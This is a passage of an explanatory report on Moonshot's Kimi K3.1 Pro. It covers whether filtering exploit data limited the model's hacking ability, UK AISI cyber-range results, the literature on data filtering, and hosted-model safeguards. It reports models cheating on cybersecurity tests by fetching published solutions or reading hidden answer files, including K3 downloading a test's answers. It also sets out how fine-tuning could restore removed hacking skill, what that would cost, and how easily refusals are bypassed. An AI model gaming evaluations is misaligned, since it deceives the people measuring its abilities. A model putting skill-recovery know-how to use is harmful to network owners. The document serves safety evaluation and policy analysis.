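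General skill therefore can't be the only thing that matters. GPT-5.6 Sol may have had more security material in its training, or K3 may have had unusually little. The second would fit The Decoder's conjecture that K3 learned from the answers of a model whose classifiers blocked exploits. K3 would then have been much worse at exploits than its programming ability allowed, and could have improved a lot quickly. This would explain the size of the jump, but not which part of the new training caused it.

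Cognition's SWE-2 could help answer that. It also started from K3, and Cognition gave it further reinforcement learning for coding, which raised its score by five or six points on many coding tests. If SWE-2 were also clearly better than K3 at exploits, that would be good evidence for Moonshot's explanation, provided Cognition's training tasks contained little security work.

### The missing controls

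Maier calls the result "a rare with-and-without comparison" and thinks that other developers could be asked for the same. He is right to give Moonshot credit. Most developers who filter their training data could report only whether the new model scored higher or lower than the old one. With only that comparison, Moonshot would have reported a rise from 33.3% to 81.0%, and readers might have concluded that the filter was useless. To estimate the filter's effect, Moonshot needed a version of the same model built to the same recipe but without the filter. It also published a result that makes its safeguard look modest.

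Moonshot compared only two versions of the model, which differed in both their mid-training data and their reinforcement learning tasks. A third version with only one of the two removals would have shown which mattered more, and whether filtering mid-training data, the harder job, is worth the effort.

It would also help to know whether Moonshot replaced the removed material with other data. If it just trained on less, the filtered model might be slightly worse at everything, and its lower exploit score would have little to do with security. The usual way to check is to train a third version with the same amount of randomly chosen material removed. It would be easier to give both existing versions an ordinary programming test, where equal scores would mean that the loss was specific to exploits.

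Another possibility is that the filter removed answers to the test from the training data without reducing the model's hacking skill. The test uses disclosed flaws, and people often publish detailed accounts of such flaws soon after disclosure. The unfiltered version's training data may have included some of these accounts, which could explain the whole difference of two tasks. Moonshot could rule this out by using only flaws disclosed after it had collected its training data.

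Models can also find answers during a test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With no special instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of all passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution or reading the hidden string from a file the testers had left accessible. Excluding those passes, the average was 26.1%. Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating, but eight still cheated after the sternest warning. K3 had downloaded a test's answers in August.

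Moonshot's test depends on retrieving a hidden string, so it needs the same kind of audit. If both versions could take a shortcut on some tasks, they would pass those tasks regardless of skill, and the measured effect of the removal would be too small. For example, if five of the 21 tasks had shortcuts, only the other 16 would compare the versions' skill. The released model would have solved 12 of those 16 (75%), and the other version 14 (87.5%).

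Some unexpected solutions are genuine. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is Now Our Best Hacking Model* (Tsarimi, 2026) describes a test in which DeepSeek's model gained code execution on all 11 vulnerable targets. A review of every command found that six attacks followed the planned route and five used another. The test also included four targets whose flaw the testers had repaired, and the model got into none of them. Repaired targets are a simple and useful control, because a model that appears to succeed against one has either found a second flaw or got the answer in some other way. Neither Antipov nor Maier mentions repaired targets or a review of the solutions in Moonshot's test.

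Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because Moonshot has published the weights of only one of the two versions. A later test by the UK's AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), could measure only the hacking ability that remained after the removal. Moonshot could make its result much more informative, with no further training, if it published how many tasks the test had and which ones each version solved.

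## What outside tests found after the release

On 8 December 2026, five weeks after Moonshot published the weights, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that K3.1 Pro was about as capable of attacking simulated company networks as Claude Mythos 5, a hosted model that Anthropic released in June. No open-weight model had reached that level before. AISI took Mythos 5 to represent the best that hosted models could do in June, although it is not Anthropic's strongest model.

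### The three simulated networks

In July, K3 had reached step 17 of 32 on average in The Last Ones, a network with weak defenses. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete that network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's authority on computer security.

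*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes three of these ranges and how the institute ran the models on them. Both models used the same agent software and had access to the tools in Kali Linux, an operating system made for security testing. Neither could reach the internet, so they couldn't download a test's answers as K3 had done in August. The institute switched off Mythos 5's safeguards and used K3.1 Pro as offered through an API. Each attempt could use up to 200 million tokens, twice the limit in July.

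The easiest range, Doing Life, imitates a small company that has followed basic security advice. Every machine runs antivirus software, and the company has disabled the weaker ways of logging in. The machines also sign their messages cryptographically, which makes the messages hard to forge or alter. The model starts inside the network, as if an attacker already controlled the library's label computer, and has to complete a 23-step attack.

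In Doing Life Advanced, the model starts outside the network and has no password. At first it can reach only a website that the designers deliberately left vulnerable. The machines behind the website run up-to-date software, and their user accounts have fewer privileges.

Zero Energy is the hardest range the institute has built. Its designers planted no route through it, and a security review found no known way to break in. To get through, a model has to find a weakness the designers didn't know about.

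### What the two models achieved

| Range | Attempts by each model | Finished by K3.1 Pro | Finished by Mythos 5 | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 10 | 3 | 2 | On average, step 20 for K3.1 Pro and step 19 for Mythos 5, out of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced | 10 | 1 | 0 | Similar on average; Mythos 5 got as far as step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | 12 | 0 | 0 | Neither model built a complete attack |

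K3.1 Pro finished more attempts than Mythos 5, but the difference is far too small to show that K3.1 Pro is better. Mythos 5 finished two of ten attempts on Doing Life, so K3.1 Pro would have had to finish eight for the difference to be statistically significant. If the true success rates were 30% and 20%, the institute would need nearly 300 attempts by each model to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Faisal reports that the institute itself warned that ten to twelve attempts per range can't rule out modest differences in either direction.

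The averages are more informative because they also count unfinished attempts. On Doing Life, K3.1 Pro completed all 23 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 20 steps overall, so the other seven attempts must have reached about step 19 on average. By the same calculation, Mythos 5's eight unfinished attempts reached about step 18 on average. Both models usually failed near the end, so a model only slightly better at the last few steps might finish much more often.

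Each successful run by K3.1 Pro cost about $42 at API prices. An attacker would also have to pay for failed runs. If those cost the same, one finished attack on Doing Life would cost about $140 on average, and one on the harder version about $420. The real figures could be higher because a failed run may use its whole token budget, and the $420 estimate is very uncertain because it is based on one success in ten attempts. Even so, a company can lose far more than this in a break-in.

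The institute concluded that both models can attack small networks with basic protection by themselves and can work around the antivirus software. In July, it had judged K3 capable of attacking only weakly defended systems.

### The gap at the top

OpenAI's newest models did much better on Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it 11 times before a technical fault stopped its last attempt. The institute had switched off the cyber safeguards on both models.

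Chance can't explain a result of 12 out of 12 against 0 out of 12. Thesis9 reports that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, which may explain part of the difference. The comparison with K3.1 Pro is fair only if K3.1 Pro's runs had the same error. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the institute used as a control, never solved the range. If it also had the head start, the error alone wasn't enough for a model to solve the range.

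GPT-5.6 Sol got a perfect score on Moonshot's exploit test but could not get through a network with no known weakness. A perfect score on that test is therefore far from the limit of what hosted models can do.

The results on Zero Energy support Moonshot's claim that K3.1 Pro does not extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability. GPT-6 Astra, which was already available for comparison when Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, solved a network that K3.1 Pro could not. But K3.1 Pro would break the stricter rule in Constantin's paraphrase, which compares a new model only with other open models. Although the removals had put it just behind another open model on Moonshot's exploit test, it was the first open model to reach the level of Mythos 5 on the institute's networks.

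### Limits of the test

As in the July test, nobody defends these networks, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. Antivirus software can block a suspicious program, but no security team shuts the intruder out or changes the passwords. The institute's results don't show how often K3.1 Pro would succeed against an active security team.

The designers also planted a route through both versions of Doing Life, but a real network may have none, or several that its owner has overlooked. All three networks run entirely on the company's own machines, while many real companies keep much of their data with cloud services, where an attacker faces different obstacles.

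The institute did not test exploit development. This is a serious gap in the evidence about the removals, because Moonshot reported their effect on that skill. K3's results in July had already shown that success on a range is weak evidence about exploit development. Similarly, K3.1 Pro's low score in BB Arena, which tests attacks on web software, did not predict that it could match Mythos 5 on a network.

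Testing K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench, the browser test from July, would also be useful because K3's result provides a baseline. According to TechInformed, ExploitBench grades 16 separate capabilities, so it could show whether K3.1 Pro had improved at every stage of an exploit or only at the early ones.

### Why the test can't measure the removals

The institute could run only the released model, because Moonshot hasn't published the version trained without the removals. Mythos 5 can't substitute for that version, because it comes from another company and differs in size, training data and nearly everything else.

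The published results don't show whether the removals lowered K3.1 Pro's success rate on Doing Life. The model finished three attempts out of ten, the same as Mythos 5. The removals halved its success rate if the unfiltered version would have finished six, but made no difference on this range if the unfiltered version would also have finished three.

Moonshot's filtering may have had a smaller effect on the model's ability to attack networks than on its ability to write exploits, because attacking a network relies heavily on general skills that the filtered training still developed. Writing exploits for known flaws is also probably less useful in the harder version of Doing Life, where the machines have up-to-date software. But this is a guess about how the model gets through the ranges. Moonshot could check it by running both versions of the model on a range, although ten attempts with each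 would detect only a very large effect.

It also matters whether the institute used Moonshot's own API, since the hosted model may differ from the downloadable one. The institute had outside companies host the other open models it tested in July. If it did so again, it tested the published weights directly. The institute evidently sees no difference between the hosted and downloadable versions, since it concluded that the abilities of June's best hosted models are now openly available.

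### Refusals

K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of the institute's tasks. The testers didn't need to modify the model or use a jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Refusals had rarely interfered with their earlier tests of open models either.

*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), a study from the research organization FAR.AI, found that the model refuses nearly all direct harmful requests but that these refusals are easy to overcome. This is compatible with the institute's finding, because the FAR.AI researchers made openly harmful requests, including some about chemical and biological attacks, while the institute had the model attack the institute's own simulated networks.

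A model that has learned to refuse to help with attacks still has the skill to help. Moonshot's removals were supposed to leave part of that skill out of the model, so that less would remain if the refusals failed. In July the institute noted that anyone with the weights can often easily undo refusal training. The institute's range results therefore give a better idea of what Moonshot released than the model's refusals do.

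### How far open models trail hosted ones

Researchers often express the difference between open and hosted models as a lag. They take the best open model, find the hosted model that performs about as well, and count the months between them. The result depends on the models and tests they choose and the date they count from.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure came from 70 short tasks, ranging from puzzles for people with little security knowledge to problems for experts with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The seven-month figure came from The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost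 seven months older. AISI gave this result less weight because it had only a few ranges.

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis from the research group Epoch AI, estimated a longer lag using an index of cyber ability. The index draws on several security benchmarks, much as Epoch's general index, described in *Epoch Capabilities Index*, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The best open model on the cyber index was GLM-5.3. The estimate does not cover Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, which had not come out yet.

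| Published | Open model | Basis of comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026, AISI | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, on 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| July 2026, AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, on 70 short tasks | 5 months |
| July 2026, AISI | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5, on a cyber range | Almost 7 months |
| October 2026, Barry | GLM-5.3 | Best hosted models, on an index of cyber ability | 6–7 months |
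| December 2026, AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5, on three cyber ranges | About 4.5 months |

These estimates may count from different dates, which would make them closer than they look. The institute measures from the release of the hosted model to the release of the open one. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe Epoch's result as the gap between the best open model "today" and hosted models from six to seven months ago. By that count, the lag grows each day until a better open model appears. K3.1 Pro was about four and a half months behind Mythos 5 when Moonshot announced it, about five when the weights came out, and six when the institute published its test.

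The institute says the lag has "broadly held", since four and a half months falls within the span of its July estimates. But the December test used only cyber ranges, and the July estimate based on a cyber range was almost seven months. By that comparison, the lag has shrunk by more than two months. This could be due to real progress by open models, or to the use of new networks and a different hosted model.

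Matching K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 may also make the lag look too short. The lag should be measured from the release of the first hosted model that reached K3.1 Pro's level. If Mythos Preview would do as well on the new ranges, the lag would start in April and be about six months. The lag could instead be shorter if K3.1 Pro turned out to match a hosted model released after June.

Two models can also look equal because a test is too easy or too hard for both. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview looked similar on benchmarks where both were close to the maximum score, though Mythos Preview is much better at developing exploits. Zero Energy was too hard for both K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5. Neither model finished any of its attempts, which could have happened even if one was considerably better than the other. The claim that they are equal therefore depends mostly on the two versions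 of Doing Life.

Even so, the December test showed what the institute could not say in July, whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. K3.1 Pro did so on network attacks by October, despite the removals.

None of these estimates is precise enough to show whether the removals lengthened the lag. On Moonshot's exploit test, the version of K3.1 Pro without the removals scored 57.2 points higher than K3, which had come out 99 days earlier. At that pace, the 9.5-point gap between the two versions of K3.1 Pro equals a little over two weeks of progress. This conversion is very rough because it uses a few tasks and one company's models, but a delay of that size would be too small to detect in estimates that differ from each other by months.

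## What research shows about limiting a skill by removing data

Research on smaller models offers clearer evidence about filtering in general than Moonshot's exploit test or AISI's cyber ranges, which can't show how much the removals achieved. Researchers can afford to train one small model with the material and one without, and then try to restore what is missing. However, most of these studies concern biology and medicine, and most involve filtering data before pretraining. Moonshot tried to limit a programming skill and, as far as it has disclosed, filtered only the data used in later stages of training.

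### How data filtering works

Training collections contain too many documents for people to read, so developers use software to sort them. The simplest method is to flag every document that contains a word from a set list. This is fast and takes little computing power, but it ignores context. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of the word "virus", which can refer to a disease or to malicious software.

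A classifier can take context into account. In this use, it is a small model trained on labeled examples to score how likely a document is to be about the unwanted subject. The developer chooses a threshold and removes every document that scores above it.

Suppose a collection of 10,000 programming documents includes 200 that teach exploit writing. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Threshold | Exploit documents caught | Exploit documents missed | Useful documents lost |
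|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 170 | 30 | 300 |
| 0.2 | 196 | 4 | 1,500 |

With the middle threshold, the filter wrongly flags only 3% of the useful documents, but useful documents are so much more common than exploit documents that they make up 64% of what it removes. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 catches 26 more exploit documents and loses another 1,200 useful ones. The note about repairing the library's label program, which mentions that long names used to overwrite the copy count, might score 0.4. The filter would keep it at the two higher thresholds and remove it at the lowest.

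Developers can combine a word list with a classifier. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a word list to flag documents with at least two terms related to biological threats, about 8% of their pretraining documents. In one version, a classifier then reviewed the flagged mid-training documents and cleared nearly half of them, which reduced the share removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

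It is hard to tell in advance whether a filter will work. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of six ways to detect information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On test documents written by an AI model, the most accurate method was a large model given written instructions. But when the researchers added this classifier to their filter as a second check on real data, it didn't reduce the trained model's knowledge of these weapons, and even raised it slightly. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

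A filter can also remove individual words and sentences instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford scored every token, so that an article on farming would lose only its medical passages. Filtering by token reduced medical ability as much as removing whole documents did, with less loss of ability in the neighboring subject of biology. A filter for security material could similarly remove the sentence about overwriting from the label program's repair note and keep the code. But the code would still include the new line that checks the length, which points to the flaw.

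### Results in biology and medicine

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, some with the flagged biology data and some without it. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on a version of the test that doesn't list possible answers, so a model can't pick one by elimination. The researchers found no clear loss in general knowledge, reading comprehension or common sense.

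Anthropic's filter had a smaller effect. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Performance on code, prose and ordinary science did not fall significantly. Chen and colleagues describe the model only as medium-sized, and even without filtering its score on the weapons questions was so close to guessing that the result is a weak guide to how filtering would affect a more capable model.

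Rathi and Radford removed medical tokens from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model scored near chance on two medical exams and predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power.

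The effect grew with model size in this study and in two others. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested language models with up to 5 billion parameters. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general language patterns, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models also learn the details of a subject, which requires the missing data.

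K3.1 Pro has 560 times as many parameters as the largest of these models, so the trend may not hold for it. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that filtering misses.

### How thorough a filter has to be

Even small models can learn a skill from very little data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French although its developers had selected English documents, because some of those contained French phrases. Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabeled some tokens in their own experiments. When the filter was fairly accurate, even a small increase in errors made it much less effective. A stricter threshold made up for some of this, but the models then did worse on everything.

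Roland and colleagues tested a much leakier filter by leaving half of their training data unlabeled. The filtered models learned the unwanted subjects about as well as an unfiltered model does after 85% of its training. The figure was 60% with an alternative method, which collects knowledge of each subject in a separate part of the network that the developer can later delete.

OpenAI saw no clear benefit from removing only part of the data. It roughly halved the amount of material from several biology collections in the training data for gpt-oss, an open-weight model it published in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained on the full amount. The two did about equally well on biology. They also differ in other ways, so the comparison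 doesn't isolate the effect of removing data, but the finding fits the other results.

These experiments suggest the effect would be small if Moonshot removed only half of its security material. If it removed nearly everything from the later stages, something else must explain the small effect on its exploit test.

### Missing facts and missing practice

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works against precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not against general tendencies such as writing insults. Exploit writing doesn't fit either category well. It takes some precise facts, such as how a certain browser manages its memory, but also debugging and planning, skills that Moonshot wanted to keep and that a model can learn from almost any programming data.

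A model usually can't work out missing biology knowledge by reasoning. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viral proteins from the training data, their model got worse mainly at those families. What it knew about the others didn't make up for the missing data. In software, a model can often find a missing fact by trying things out. For example, it can type a longer name into the label program, look at what the printer does, and try again. Biology experiments seldom give results that quickly, and the model would need a laboratory to run them.

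The model may also receive the missing information along with the task. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question, and the models then did well. In Moonshot's exploit test, the model similarly gets the source code and a hint. It still has to work out how to use that information, but general programming skill helps most with this part. It is therefore not surprising that the difference was only 9.5 points, even if the filter removed a lot of knowledge.

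In an autumn forum post, O'Brien (2026), *Deep Ignorance*'s lead author, reconsidered his view that a model would be of little help to attackers who could already look up the information, since they could use it themselves. He can program, but he still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. An attacker who already knows about a flaw could likewise benefit from an agent that works on the exploit all night.

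Some evidence suggests that filtering can work on security material too. Roland and colleagues removed four subjects from training data, including cybersecurity. For that subject, they removed research papers but kept a large amount of ordinary code. In models with 800 million parameters, removing such subjects made the model worse at predicting text about them and almost no worse at predicting other text. This shows that a developer can separate writing about security from general text and code. But the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, and a model can be bad at predicting security papers and still be good at working out why a program crashes.

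K3's results are better evidence that programming skill isn't enough, since K3 came close to the best US models at programming but was far behind them at exploits. K3 lacked something those models had learned. If they learned it from security data, a filter could in principle keep a model from learning it. But the missing ability could also have been persistence on long tasks, which no security filter would remove.

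In Moonshot's own comparison, however, the filtered version of K3.1 Pro kept about five sixths of the improvement over K3 on the exploit test. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a harmful skill from a useful one when the two overlap heavily. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, an article on the same research, calls this a deeper open problem that also applies to filtering.

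The results on biology therefore probably overstate how well filtering would work against exploit writing. O'Brien was more hopeful in an earlier comment. He thought it would plausibly be difficult to separate attack knowledge from ordinary software engineering, but said he had once thought the same about biology. To test this, researchers would have to filter security material from the pretraining data of a model large enough to write exploits, then measure how well it writes them.

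### Removal late in training

The two main filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained without the unwanted biology text from the start of pretraining, but K3.1 Pro began with whatever K3 had already learned from the public web. Leaving out a thousand accounts of software flaws makes less difference to a model that has already trained on thousands of them than to one that has trained on none.

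Removing knowledge after pretraining is difficult. Researchers have tried unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it does worse on a chosen subject. O'Brien and colleagues report that fine-tuning can consistently undo unlearning within several hundred steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. Moonshot instead withheld new material and didn't try to suppress what the model had already learned. This avoids the side effects of unlearning but leaves the old knowledge intact and easy to use.

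Still, filtering the later stages can matter a lot. In one comparison, Roland and colleagues trained a model without data on any of the four subjects, then trained it on one of them in a short additional phase. It ended up about as good at that subject as a model trained on it from the start. A developer who filtered only the pretraining data could therefore lose most of the benefit by letting the same material back in during mid-training.

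Late filtering also suits a skill better than a body of facts, because a model gets most of its practice at multi-step tasks from reinforcement learning. The protection is weaker if the tasks left after filtering provide similar practice.

Maiwald and colleagues saw something similar in their protein models. They further trained a filtered model with 3 billion parameters on experimental results for non-viral proteins, which the filter permitted. Its score on predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. But the same training improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead.

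K3.1 Pro shows a similar pattern. Training on permitted tasks raised its exploit score far above K3's, and the version that also had the security material scored higher still. The protein experiment suggests that such a gap between the two versions can be real and persist while the filtered model improves a lot. It also shows that permitted training can recover much of a skill even when the developer filtered the data before pretraining.

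### What fine-tuning can restore

Fine-tuning a model on the data that was filtered out can restore the missing skill. The model doesn't start from scratch, because it already knows the language, the general subject and how to reason about it. K3.1 Pro is already very good at programming, so it should learn about exploits faster than a model that can't program.

The main experiments differ in how hard the researchers tried to restore the missing subject.

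| Study | Model size (parameters) | Material removed | Result of further training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biology related to threats | Still below the unfiltered model after about 300 million tokens |
| Chen and colleagues | "Medium" | Information on weapons of mass destruction | No test |
| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Medicine | Caught up, but the largest model needed up to 13 times as many tokens as one with unlearning |
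| Roland and colleagues | 50 million to 5 billion | Four subjects, including cybersecurity | Half a million tokens restored little in the largest models |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 8 million to 3 billion | Viral proteins | Caught up for less than $80 in computing |

The effects of filtering last longer than those of unlearning, but the results are favorable partly because the researchers allowed little training. Roland and colleagues expected more data to partly restore the skill. Maiwald and colleagues used a lot of data and closed nearly the whole gap at every model size.

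Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the results of *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues presented resistance to about 10,000 steps of fine-tuning as a record. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with suitable data could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. O'Brien has said that the filtered models still performed well below the unfiltered one after those 10,000 steps, so a full reversal would presumably cost more. Even several times $100 would be no real obstacle, and *Deep Ignorance* itself notes that a few thousand more steps would add very little to the cost.

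The main expense of fine-tuning may be collecting good data, which O'Brien and colleagues suggest could cost tens of thousands of dollars. They also suggest that truly dangerous material may be much harder to collect than the fairly harmless biology material they used. The difficulty and expense of collecting data offer much weaker protection against hacking, because a great deal of material about software flaws is public so that students and defenders can learn from it. Much of what Moonshot filtered out probably came from the same public sources.

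For K3.1 Pro, the basic computing cost of training on 300 million tokens would be around $600 at the prices Maiwald and colleagues assumed. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per token for each active weight, and the model has about 104 billion active weights, so the total would be about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. That is eight times as many as in the most compute-intensive recovery they measured. Such a large model would run less efficiently and might need more text, but a small company could afford even $6,000.

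Getting access to enough chips at once is a bigger obstacle. Adjusting all 2.8 trillion weights in the usual way requires about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 45 terabytes in total. Holding that much takes more than 500 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Methods that leave the original weights alone and train a small set of additional ones need far less memory, perhaps not much more than running the model.

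Training on text may not be enough to restore a skill that depends on practice. Reinforcement learning requires suitable targets, reliable automatic checks and a very large number of long attempts, which makes it much more expensive than training on text. It also requires engineers who can keep a training run stable across hundreds of chips. Few people can do this, but some companies outside Moonshot can, as Cognition showed when it made SWE-2 from K3.

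O'Brien now thinks his own paper was too optimistic about data filtering. "Data filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight safety," he wrote in the same forum post, because attackers can fine-tune a model or supply the missing information themselves. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but to fail as models become more capable, and he called Moonshot's results "pretty weak".

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

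Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous the model could become if someone trained it further for harmful purposes. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a serious assessment of an open-weight model has to include changes that a malicious user could realistically make.

Wallace and colleagues therefore made versions of the larger model that were as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good data and millions of dollars for computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI did not publish these versions.

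Further training improved the model substantially on many biology tests, partly because it stopped refusing to answer. It still did worse than OpenAI's hosted model o3 on most of OpenAI's own tests, and about as well as o3 on a set of outside tests. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already did about as well as the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release.

In cybersecurity, the model did slightly better on professional-level security puzzles, but the improvement was within the margin of error. On the cyber ranges, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that even the retrained versions did not reach "High" capability in either field, the level at which a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm.

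Fine-tuning could still make a model better at hacking. Wallace and colleagues found that most failures had little to do with security. The model managed its time badly, had trouble with its tools or gave up on a promising approach too soon, and more security training couldn't do much about those problems.

K3.1 Pro has these weaknesses to a much lesser degree. It can keep working through a long series of failed attempts and has completed attacks on cyber ranges, so security training might help it more than it helped gpt-oss. But it already solves 81.0% of Moonshot's exploit tasks without such training, so the training may add less on targets of that difficulty.

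OpenAI's estimate could also have been too low. The researchers acknowledged that they had a fairly small collection of security tasks, with no real flaws that were still unknown to the software's makers, and that they used simple agent software. A worst-case test can show that a model is at least this dangerous after further training, but someone with better data may make it more dangerous.

### A test for K3.1 Pro

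To test whether the limit lasts, Moonshot could fine-tune both versions of K3.1 Pro, the one trained with the removed data and the one trained without it, on the same security material. It would increase the amount of material in stages and test both versions on several hundred exploit tasks after each stage. The material must not contain the test tasks or their solutions.

Researchers should also fine-tune the unfiltered version. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the filtered version scores 40% on a harder test and the unfiltered version scores 55%. If the same fine-tuning raises them to 55% and 70%, removing the data still makes a 15-point difference. Comparing the fine-tuned filtered version with the original unfiltered one would wrongly suggest a complete recovery. Maiwald and colleagues checked for this by comparing models that had received the same further training.

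If the two versions reached the same level after a few thousand dollars' worth of training, the removals would barely slow a capable attacker. If a clear gap remained after a million dollars' worth, the removals would be a useful safeguard and evidence that filtering the later stages can work even for a programming skill. Moonshot should also repeat the test with only ordinary programming tasks, since many users will train the model on those without meaning to improve its hacking.

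The full comparison requires access to the unfiltered version, but outsiders can still do what OpenAI did by training the model further from its published weights and measuring how capable it becomes. This would show how capable an attacker could make the model, though not how much the data removal contributed to limiting it.

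## How Western labs limit hacking with their models

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly leave hacking ability in their models and control who can use it, whereas Moonshot tried to keep some of it out of K3.1 Pro's weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes the company's two newest models as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, but users have to apply for Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. This kind of access control works only for hosted models.

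### The layers on a hosted model

A hosted model can have up to six layers of safeguards, and a request meets them in roughly the order given here.

The developer can check who a user is before the model receives any request. An ordinary account requires little proof of identity, but people who want help with advanced security work have to prove who they are. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and organizations also supply a business registration number. This deters attackers who want to stay anonymous and makes it harder for banned users to return. Honest users lose time and some privacy, and those without the right documents are refused access.

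The developer has to control every account, and even then it may know too little about its users. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Classifiers then check the request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes two stages. First, a small detector called a probe reads the activity inside the model as it processes the request and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged requests, and Anthropic uses both results to decide whether to block them. Classifiers stop requests that the model might have answered, but they also block some legitimate work. They depend on the developer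 running the model, because anyone with their own copy can leave the classifiers out.

If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it. Refusals are the only one of the six layers stored in the weights. Anthropic (2026) measured them by switching off the added safeguards and giving its models 61 harmful cyber requests, ten times each. Mythos 5.1 refused 88.5% of them and Opus 5.5 refused 81.0%. The refusals rarely affected honest users in this test. Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, refused 84.3% of the harmful requests and helped with 98.9% of a matching set of sensitive but permitted ones. The developer only needs to train the model to refuse, but the refusals won't last unless it keeps the weights private.

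Layers of safeguards block more harmful requests together than any one does alone. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of harmful requests (an invented figure) and the model complies with 11.5%, as Mythos 5.1 did. If the two failed independently, about 0.6% of harmful requests would get past both. The real figure is probably higher, because a request that looks innocent enough to get past the classifier is also more likely to be answered by the model.

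Classifiers can also check the model's answer. A request to finish a half-written test for the library's label program may look like ordinary debugging until the answer shows that the test takes over the machine. Blocking the answer can interrupt a long task that the user has already paid for. Checking answers also requires all of them to pass through the developer's servers.

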